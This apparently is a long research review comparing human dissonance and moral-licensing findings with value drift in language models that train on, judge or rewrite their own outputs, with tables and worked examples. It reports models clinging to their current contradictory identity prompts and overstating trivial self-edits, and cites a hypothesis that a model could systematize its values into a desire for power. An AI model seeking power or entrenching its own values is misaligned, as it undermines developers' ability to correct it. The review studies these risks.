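| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
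|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Among students who chose Bonnie's Best, three quarters of the shift came before they committed themselves. Students who chose Splendor showed no significant shift on this measure. In Festinger's theory, such shifts come after commitment. Simon and colleagues instead propose that the mind settles into a coherent state much as a network does, with reasons and the options they support strengthening each other.

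The second experiment sorts people by what they chose, so it also has the weakness that Chen and Risen identified in free-choice studies. The first experiment is less exposed to this problem because the random location drove most of the choices. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports a similar pattern in five experiments on snacks, where ratings of both pleasure and nutrition shifted to favour the snack people chose.

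These students did not need to adopt a principle, such as "time matters more than money", for their ratings to become more consistent. A model that grades answers on several criteria might do the same. If it favours the candid answer about the sister's novel, it might also score that answer higher for kindness, and the agreement between the two scores would then be weak evidence that the answer was good. Simon (2008) notes that if constructed preferences lasted, one decision would constrain many later ones, though the little evidence available suggested that these preferences were narrow in scope. Self-training could make such a shift last in a model, but this is an inference.

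### Many values recast as one

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a more ambitious route to consistency, in which an agent learns to represent its values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare.

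Suppose a model is frank about medical risks and tactful about creative work. It could come to treat both habits as cases of one rule, "say whatever does the listener the most good". The rule is simple and covers new cases, such as feedback on a business plan. But unlike the old habit of frankness, it would permit a lie about a diagnosis if the lie did more good than the truth. Ngo has a similar worry. For example, he suggests that a model valuing curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematize these into a desire for power.

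In Ngo's account, a preference for simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. Ordinary training favours both, since neural networks tend to learn simple solutions but change only a little with each update. Ngo also describes two ways a model's own reasoning could contribute. Training might build into the weights the model's thoughts about how to trade one goal against another. Or developers might reward a model for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, and it might come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify, in which case having to state its values would help determine what they were.

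The opposite can happen too. A model that values acquiring resources might train only on tasks where money is the only resource, and come to value only money. Ngo calls this value concretization.

Readers of the post questioned why an agent would systematize at all. Ngo argued in the discussion that conflicting rules leave some questions without a defined answer, and that a capable mind would notice and correct this. Some readers were not persuaded, and suggested that an agent could follow whichever of two conflicting values is stronger at that moment. It could also add an exception, as chess players do when they learn that the standard values of the pieces change with the position. Exceptions would make the agent's choices more predictable but its values more complicated.

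Another reader argued that systematization is largely a habit of educated Westerners, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's interviews in Philadelphia. Haidt told people stories about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. University students readily gave reasons for their judgments, but working-class adults were often baffled that he asked for reasons. A third reader doubted that even committed utilitarians have simplified their values, and suspected that only the verbal part of them is utilitarian and that it conflicts with the rest.

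These objections weaken the claim that capable agents will systematize their values by default. Training might still teach them to do so, and developers do train models to justify their answers. Ngo himself thinks AI systems may systematize much less than people do, and he offers the idea as a hypothesis, without experimental evidence.

### Alice, Rick and the church

Alex Turner has used shard theory to describe how a person's values might change without any simplifying principle. In his account, values drift when rewards substantially alter the balance among the shards active in everyday situations.

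Turner's example is Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man called Rick. Her happiness with Rick strengthens shards for pleasing him. She would reject a plan to convert in order to please him, but she decides to go to church with him, reasoning that it is respectful and interesting and that she can leave if she notices she is being persuaded. Going to church turns out to be rewarding, the rewards build up a religious shard, and eventually she converts. Turner treats her reasons as rationalizations that the shards for pleasing Rick have shaped so that her other values don't block the plan.

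A reader objected that shards do not have separate models of the world. If the prediction that churchgoing leads to conversion can influence Alice's wish to please Rick, it can also influence her atheism, which should then weigh just as strongly against the plan. Turner answered that some planning may be unconscious, so not every prediction would be available to every shard, but he said he was unsure how this would work.

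Another reader suggested a version without deception. Alice imagines fragments of a plan, such as sitting close to Rick or seeing him pleased, and keeps the ones that none of her values oppose. Together the fragments amount to going to church, although no part of her aimed at conversion.

This simpler version is more plausible and closer to self-training, where each update can reward an answer that looks acceptable on its own. A model might give sensible reasons for every answer it selects, yet never mention in them how the selections together are changing its values. Similarly, Alice's reasons may all have been true without helping anyone predict her conversion.

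### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Researchers can observe a model stating its values by letting it write its own system prompt. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, did this with six models, each starting from an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Each model completed three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it was asked to make itself happier, and three in which it was asked to create a better version of itself. Nearly all of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

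For the runs in which models were asked for a better version, Stroganov also checked whether the changes made any difference. Each model answered its own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (of 9) | Drafts rejected (%) | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
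|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The Claude models usually stopped within three rounds. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and it still had not stopped. At round 50, GPT-4o wrote of a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels, for example changing "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". Stopping also depended on the task. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs without a goal but in only 7 of the 18 that asked for improvement.

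The models' stated values were more alike than their stopping behaviour. For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in the first or last prompt of at least five of the nine runs, usually from the first round. GPT-4o mostly expressed honesty through words such as "accurate" and "transparent". Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own earlier answers more than the other models' answers, so the models seem mainly to have used the loop to write down tendencies they already had.

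The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped vocabulary for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) after including it in an earlier prompt. Gemini and GPT-4o kept swapping one set of terms for another, while the Claude models tended to shorten their prompts. One Sonnet run cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

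That prompt no longer mentions helpfulness, but this does not show that Sonnet had become less helpful, just as keeping the word "honesty" does not show that a model stayed honest. Stroganov warns that the experiment measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. The comparison of answers relied on each model's own judgment, so it can show only whether the model could detect a difference. The stopping rates are also rough because each condition had only three runs.

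### Coding agents with written values

A written value can affect conduct. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) studied agents based on Claude Opus 5 that repeatedly improved a program over 15 sessions. They gave some agents short value statements drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For example, agents given "openness" were told to prefer bold changes, and those given "conservation" were told to reuse proven approaches. Other agents received either no value statement or an irrelevant text of similar length.

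One task was a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon. With fixed values, every openness agent ended up searching freely over the grid or using graph cuts, while every conservation agent kept to a simpler search by columns. Liang and colleagues then repeated the task and let the agents revise their values in each session. The table shows the average final scores from ten runs per condition.

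| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent could revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task, according to a preliminary reading by Liang and colleagues.

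The agents' performance became more alike as their written values became longer and narrower. This looks more like Ngo's value concretization than systematization, though the comparison is an inference. The agents may have moderated their original values, or added so much practical advice that the original values no longer mattered. Liang and colleagues did not test the revised statements on other tasks, a test that would help distinguish these two explanations.

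Two statements that seem to express the same value can also lead to different results depending on their wording. When the researchers rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules, the average score fell to 559,659, and a version about outcomes scored 561,063. Both scores were significantly below the original's, although the rewrites were also longer.

### Contradictory identities that persist

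A 2026 experiment on identity prompts gives some reason to doubt that revision removes contradictions, even though a model can compare the sentences in its own description. The experimenter took descriptions from an earlier study that identified a model with, for example, its weights, its character or a single conversation. Each was paired with a version containing contradictions, most of them newly written with a language model's help. One version told the model that it cared about things beyond the conversation, but also that caring requires it to persist.

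Each of five models received one description as its system prompt and rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of several others. Across 4,200 trials, every coherent description had a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when a contradictory description was already in the system prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of prompt and alternatives, and the second-highest in the other 12.

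GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for much of this result because in every combination they preferred the description they already had. Grok could criticize contradictions in the alternatives while calling its own contradictory description consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own prompt, but sometimes defended them as productive tensions or dismissed them as deliberate insertions.

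A high rating for the current description may partly reflect a preference for no change. The experimenter did not report the uncertainty in the averages, and the models did not revise anything. Even so, a model that repeatedly approves its own description could keep the contradictions in it, so stability over rounds is poor evidence of consistency.

### Which stage of training changes values

The prompts in these experiments did not change the models' weights. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined when training changes the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models express, first during fine-tuning on example answers and then during preference optimization. At intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

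The example answers had a large and early effect. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, about 72 per cent of the relevant answers were neutral. Fine-tuning on it raised the smallest Llama model's neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, which contains mostly supportive answers, instead raised that model's supportive answers by 15 points. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

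Preference optimization on two popular datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the lack of a "value gap" in these datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same position and differ in style or length.

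To test this explanation, the researchers made pairs of answers in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, while one other method raised it by 15 points and another did not raise it. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them. Preference optimization can therefore change values considerably, but the result depends on the pairs, the method and where the model starts.

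This may explain why DPO reliably strengthened some traits in the experiments by Roe and colleagues, where the rejected answers came from a model with less of the trait. In a loop where a model judges its own answers, it could learn much more about candour from a candid answer paired with a tactful one than from two candid answers that differ only in polish.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined whether later training can undo a value. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and trained models on mixtures of the two sets of answers. After fine-tuning had given a Llama model a partisan preference, a second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed it, however strong it was. DPO on an even mixture left most of the preference in place, and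 reversing a strong preference with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers. When training included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each question, some models did not return to an even balance with any mixture.

A model's history also affected how firmly it held a preference. Liu and colleagues tried to change the models' answers with several interventions, including one called Override that leaves the weights unchanged. Override flipped 10 per cent of answers in models that had started neutral and later become Republican, but only 2 per cent in models that had leaned Republican throughout. The researchers sorted models into broad bands, so the second group may just have had stronger preferences. But the difference shows why an average rating at the end of training may not reveal how consistent a value will be under pressure.

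These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on data they had not written. If the results extend to self-training, values are most likely to be set or reset when the model imitates selected answers. Self-judgment should matter most when the competing answers express different values.

### Agreement without a written goal

Suppose a model recommends candour in 70 per cent of its advice about novels and 40 per cent of its advice about paintings. For each prompt it writes two answers, and when one is candid and the other tactful, the same model as judge prefers the candid one 80 per cent of the time. A developer then trains the model to imitate the winners. If *p* is the current rate of candour, the new rate is:

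new rate = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.8

The first term covers pairs in which both answers are candid, and the second covers mixed pairs in which the judge prefers the candid answer. The table applies the formula for three rounds, assuming the judge does not change. The last row shows what would happen if the judge preferred the candid answer about paintings only 20 per cent of the time.

| Subject and judge's preference | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
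|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, judge prefers candour | 70 | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Paintings, judge prefers candour | 40 | 54 | 69 | 82 |
| Paintings, judge prefers tact | 40 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

The answers come to agree with the judge in every row, although nobody has written down a goal and the model has never described its values. If the judge prefers candour on both subjects, the gap between them narrows from 30 points to 14, so the model also becomes more consistent across subjects. If the judge prefers tact about paintings, the gap grows to 89 points, so the model's values become less consistent even as its answers agree more closely with the judge.

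A written value would not change these numbers unless something in the loop used it. Even if the model ended every round by declaring that it is always candid about creative work, the last row would still fall to 7 per cent. The declaration could affect the model's behaviour if the model read it before answering, as the coding agents did, or if the judge scored answers against it, as in training on a constitution.

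One way to test a written value is to change it and see whether conduct changes. Changing the fixed statements given to the coding agents changed their conduct, while GPT-4o's rewrites of its own prompt made no reliably detectable difference. But a statement can influence conduct without describing it accurately, and in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, models' accounts of themselves predicted their behaviour poorly.

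## Where the comparison between people and models fails

People who argue for candour often come to value it more, and a model trained on its own candid answers gives more of them. But these similar results can have different causes, so people and models may behave differently under other conditions.

A shared pattern supports only the prediction that what happened in one case will probably happen in a similar one. If training on candid answers makes a model more candid, training on tactful answers should make it more tactful. A shared mechanism would also support predictions about what stops the effect. If discomfort changes people's attitudes, giving them something else to blame for the discomfort should prevent the change, as it did when Zanna and Cooper's students could blame a pill. The pattern alone gives no reason to expect that a model's change could be prevented in a similar way.

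### One pattern from several mechanisms

Simulations by Matyas and colleagues show that a pattern of results is weak evidence of its cause. They ran the boring-task experiment with characters based on three theories, raising the payments to $5 and $200 to adjust for inflation. The table compares the characters' ratings of how enjoyable the task was, on a scale from −5 to +5, with those of the students in 1959.

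| Who rated the task | After the small payment | After the large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 1959 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Characters based on Festinger's theory | +0.92 | +0.09 |
| Characters based on Aronson's theory | +0.77 | +0.39 |
| Characters based on Bem's theory | +0.94 | −0.02 |
| Characters with no theory | +1.15 | +1.33 |

Bem's version has no step that checks for conflict or records discomfort, but its ratings are about as close to the students' ratings as those from Festinger's version.

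A much older simulation produced dissonance effects in yet another way. Shultz and Lepper (2000), in *Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, built small networks in which each thought has an activation, a number for how favourable it is, and each connection has a weight for how strongly one thought implies another. The network changes its activations to increase a total called consonance:

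consonance = the sum of *w* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ over all connected pairs

Shultz and Lepper model a student who opposes a rise in tuition fees but freely writes an essay supporting it. They set the attitude to −0.5, the essay to +0.5 and the connection between them to 0.5, so the pair contributes −0.125 to consonance. The essay's value is hard to change because the student has already written it, so the network raises consonance mainly by making the attitude more favourable. For a student with little choice, they set the connection to 0.1, so the pair contributes only −0.025 and the attitude moves much less.

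The network reproduces the effect of choice because its builders gave the two conditions different connections. But the 2024 replication found no effect of choice, so a simulation can match the published literature and still not reflect how people behave. The network's activations also change while its weights stay fixed, so these changes are more like the effect of context on a model than the effect of training.

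### How the parts correspond

The comparison holds better for some parts of the process than others. The last column is an inference from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Part | In a person | In self-training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | An essay, choice or statement | An answer that the model writes | Close |
| Prior attitude | An opinion that the person may remember wrongly | The share of sampled answers that lean one way | Partial |
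| Judge | The person, making sense of a completed act | A model scoring answers to decide which ones to train on | Partial |
| Update | A change of mind, whose cause psychologists dispute | An algorithm that changes the weights | Absent |
| Memory | A recollection of the act and its circumstances | Changed tendencies, usually with no record of the episode | Partial |

Human brains, like models, learn by changing connections, and shard theory draws on that similarity. But neither Festinger's theory nor Bem's describes a process that directly makes a chosen sentence more likely.

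### Discomfort and the training update

A training update needs no motive like the discomfort in Festinger's theory. DPO multiplies the push from each pair of answers by

1 / (1 + exp(β × margin))

where the margin is how much the model has moved towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and every pair gets a multiplier of 0.5. This is true even if the model has just written a paragraph explaining why the preferred answer is wrong. The paragraph affects the update only if the developer includes it in the training data.

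Training does resemble a person's response to inconsistency in one way, because behaviour that is out of character for the model causes a larger update. But a person can deal with an inconsistency without changing the attitude, for example by deciding that the issue is trivial. Training can succeed in several ways, such as tying the new behaviour to a particular prompt, but all of them make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

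### One act or thousands of examples

A person in a dissonance experiment usually interprets a single act, and its meaning depends on what else the person expects to do. Steele and Liu (1981), in *Making the Dissonant Act Unreflective of Self*, predicted that people who act against a value will change their attitudes less if they expect a later chance to affirm it, because the act should then seem less typical of them and so less important. A training algorithm, by contrast, cannot discount an example because of what the model will do later.

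Training combines many small updates, which makes it less sensitive than a person to one striking act and more sensitive to a faint tendency. A man who betrays a friend once may see himself differently for years, whereas one unusual answer among 10,000 has little influence on a model. Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs of a candid and a tactful answer and prefers the candid one in 5,200 of them, or 52 per cent. The model then receives 400 more updates towards candour than away from it, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 100. A person who remembered giving candid advice on 52 occasions out of 100 could not tell this from an even split.

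### Outside anchors that break the loop

Friends, opponents and events can correct a person's self-persuasion, but nobody can return the person to an earlier state or choose exactly which experiences the person learns from, as developers can with a model. Many loops that researchers call self-improvement already include outside influences. Yang and colleagues require only that the process run without continuing human annotation, and allow separate teachers, verifiers and reward models.

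In the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting training from the original model largely prevented traits from growing, but a trait can still return if the previous model writes or judges the new training answers.

Human data pulls the model towards a rate that its own answers do not determine. In the earlier example, selection doubled the odds of candour in each round, and the rate rose from 60 per cent towards 100. If the developer instead makes 30 per cent of the training data human advice, half of it candid, and the model imitates the mixture exactly, then

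new rate = 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × (rate after selection)

The rate rises to 68, 71 and 73 per cent over three rounds and never passes 75. The human data limits the growth but doesn't remove the bias in the selection. If 90 per cent of the human advice were candid, the same method would increase candour even faster at first.

An independent judge breaks the link between what the model tends to write and what it is rewarded for writing. A frozen copy of the model does this only partly, because it keeps the model's original preferences. A separately developed judge is more likely to have different preferences, although it may share some if its developers used similar data. Such a judge can also strengthen a trait that merely accompanies good answers, as Hahm and colleagues found.

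Checkable rewards depend on facts, such as whether a program runs, and not on the model's opinion of its own answer. Training on them can still change the model's values along with its accuracy. Suppose a model tutors students in mathematics, 60 per cent of its answers are blunt and the rest are gentle, and the developer keeps only the correct ones for training. If 55 per cent of the blunt answers and 50 per cent of the gentle ones are correct, each round multiplies the odds of bluntness by 1.1. The blunt share rises to 62 per cent after one round and, if the difference in accuracy persists, to about 80 per cent after ten.

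How far a model's values drift depends heavily on how its developers configured the self-training loop. An experiment on human attitude change cannot predict the drift, because the people in it have no equivalent settings.

### Moral licensing

In moral licensing, doing something good makes a person more willing to do something questionable afterward, so good conduct does not always lead to more of it. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea as a balance sheet on which people earn credit and later spend it.

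Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, proposed instead that past conduct makes people less afraid that an ambiguous act will look prejudiced, even to themselves. They tested this in three experiments with Princeton students.

In the first study, 119 students judged five negative statements about women. One group read claims about "most women", such as that most are not really smart, and rejected an average of 4.15 of them. The other group read the same claims about "some women" and rejected an average of 2.49. Both groups, and 81 students who had judged no statements, then rated whether a job selling cement to builders suited one sex better, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured men. The average rating was 4.8 in the "most women" group, 4.3 in the "some women" group, and 4.5 among the students who had judged no statements.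 Only the men's answers differed between groups.

In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The best-qualified applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. Students who had been able to pick the woman or the Black man later favoured a man or a white person for another job more than the other students did, with an average of 4.8 against 4.4. In the third experiment, with 30 students, the effect was about as large when the later answer was collected by a second experimenter who did not know about the earlier choice.

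The evidence since then is mixed. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for missing results in two ways and estimated the effect at −0.05 and 0.18. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment with 932 people and found an effect close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08) and in the opposite direction for gender (−0.50 to −0.38). In an earlier preregistered study across several laboratories, however, Ebersole and colleagues reproduced the effect of rejecting sexist statements.

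Moral licensing may depend on the situation. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues) analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 people and found more licensing when others were watching, which suggests that reputation matters. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found reliable licensing, with an effect of 0.25, only in studies that measured bad conduct afterwards. It found reliable consistency only when people first agreed to a small helpful request and then faced a larger one.

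That division fits Monin and Miller's account. Someone who helps with a small request and then refuses a larger one risks making the earlier help look insincere. But someone with a record of fairness can more easily explain an ambiguous choice that might otherwise look sexist. Monin and Miller therefore expected past good conduct to make people less willing to do something clearly wrong, but more willing to do something ambiguous.

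### Whether models show licensing

The closest test on models found consistency instead. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) described to eight open-weight models a character who had done a good, neutral or bad deed and then faced an unrelated decision. In one example, Alex has accidentally received €30 and can return all, half or none of it. They read the probability of each option directly from the model and rotated the option labels so that a bias toward the letter A could not affect the result.

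A good deed tended to make the moral choice more likely, though the effect was almost zero in one model. The difference between a good and a bad history ranged from 0.1 percentage points in the smallest OLMo model to 15.4 in Gemma 2 9B. Several good deeds generally had more effect than one. Bad deeds had less influence, and in one model, Ministral, they made the moral choice more likely, as if the character were making amends.

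La Cava and Tagarelli also looked for a cause inside the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity after good histories and after neutral ones, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read a neutral history. Adding it raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. A similar adjustment based on pleasant events with no moral content usually had less effect. This is better evidence about the mechanism than the models' choices alone, because the researchers changed a possible cause and observed the result.

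However, the experiment does not rule out licensing in models. Keeping someone else's money is clearly wrong, so by Monin and Miller's reasoning, people would probably be consistent here too. A fairer test would use an ambiguous decision, such as the one about the cement job in their study. The experiment also attributed the deeds to a character and did not change the model's weights.

Training itself has no obvious counterpart to moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel freer to behave badly afterwards. An update that rewards a candid answer makes similar answers more likely, and the algorithm keeps no record of good conduct that could make later bad conduct more acceptable. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model only slows this change. If the reference model is candid 60 per cent of the time and the reward favours candour, the best balance of reward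 and penalty is still above 60 per cent, whereas licensing would take it below 60. A model could learn to imitate licensing from stories in which a generous character later cheats, but it would then be reproducing a pattern in the text.

### Self-affirmation

Feeling good about oneself can lead to worse conduct, as in moral licensing, or prevent an attitude from changing, as in self-affirmation. In *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation*, Steele and Liu (1983) had students write essays against their own views. Before reporting their attitudes, some students completed a questionnaire about a value, such as an interest in politics and economics. The questionnaire eliminated the usual attitude change among students who held that value, but the same questions had no such effect on students who did not hold it.

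The questionnaire did not reconcile the essay with the student's opinion. Steele and Liu concluded that people do not need consistency as such. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, had already observed that newer versions of the theory seemed to be about protecting self-esteem. Later research supports the role of discomfort. In *The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations*, both the discomfort and the attitude change returned when researchers gave people feedback that contradicted their affirmation. Steele and Liu's experiments were small, with 76, 24 and 24 students, and used the kind of essay task whose choice effect failed to replicate in 2024.

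A training update involves no discomfort to relieve, so if a developer has already chosen a training pair, asking the model to write about its commitment to fairness will not weaken the update. The text itself could still change what the model writes if it is placed before the model's answers, or what the model learns if it is placed in the training prompts, as inoculation prompting does.

Steele and Liu's students changed their attitudes less after affirming an unrelated value. In the simulations by Matyas and colleagues, affirmation at first had the opposite effect, because writing about a value drew the characters' attention to moral standards that the experiment then seemed to violate. Affirmation reduced attitude change only after the researchers ruled out such conflicts, for example by defining a product's desirability as its "net usefulness". Even then, only the version based on Aronson's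 theory reproduced the result with an unrelated value. The versions based on Festinger and Bem needed a value that justified the act, such as respect for authority.

### Models that have read the experiments

Language models learn from text that probably includes accounts of the classic experiments and certainly includes many stories of people making excuses. A model that gives a humanlike result may be reproducing a pattern from that text. This may be why GPT-4o's attitude shifted more when its choice was supposedly free.

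Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested how far familiar wording explains such agreement. They took 30 moral scenarios from published research and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed. A total of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. These are three of the scenarios:

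| Change to the scenario | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. Centaur, one of the models, did no better than the Llama model it was based on, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments.

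The models are old, and newer ones may handle these changes correctly. Schröder and colleagues tested moral ratings, not attitude change, and they did not check which scenarios were in the training data. Even so, the near-perfect agreement on the published scenarios would have been misleading without the altered versions.

Training text can also make models less like the people in the original experiments. Some of the characters created by Matyas and colleagues distrusted the companies whose products they were rating, and one objected to the worm experiment because it lacked approval from an ethics board. Others treated turning pegs as a form of meditation, so the researchers had to write into the characters' memories that the task was tedious. The program for Festinger's theory also stated that people usually justify completed actions instead of reversing them, which gave the model part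 of the expected result.

### Tests that could separate imitation from other causes

Experiments with invented issues and unpublished procedures would not be enough to rule out imitation, because a model may have learned the general rule that people grow to like what they choose. A better test would vary that rule by training two small models on the same text, except for a set of invented psychology reports. In one model's reports, people who argue for a view come to like it more, and in the other's they come to like it less. Both models would then write essays and rate the topics. If their ratings moved in opposite directions, in line with the reports, imitation would be a good explanation. If both moved towards the views in their essays, the reports could not explain the shift.

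Another approach is to train a model without accounts of attitude change. Removing textbooks and research papers would be fairly simple, but that would leave stories like Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Researchers could then remove those stories too and see whether the effect shrinks at each stage. They would need a comparison model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed from its training data, because a model trained on less data may perform worse for other reasons.

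Imitation is a greater problem for experiments within a conversation than for the training update itself. If a developer repeatedly rewards a model trained only on strings of invented words for producing one of them, it will produce that word more often, even though it has no human behaviour to imitate. Human writing matters more for how the change spreads, such as whether training a model to be candid about novels also makes it more candid about medical news.

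### Why imitated tendencies still matter

A tendency that began as imitation can still affect what a model does. For example, a model might favour the answer it has just defended because characters in novels do so. If the developer uses the model's verdict to choose which answer to train on, the update is the same whatever the origin of the preference.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, also dispute that models only copy their data. They note that models often show larger biases than people do and have developed biases towards invented groups whose members were equally good candidates. The second finding is stronger evidence, because a model could also exaggerate a human bias after learning a simplified textbook account of it.

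In hiring experiments, people working with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Such decisions can enter the text and ratings that developers use to train later models. Human data would then be a weaker check on those models, because some of the judgments in it would have come from a model.
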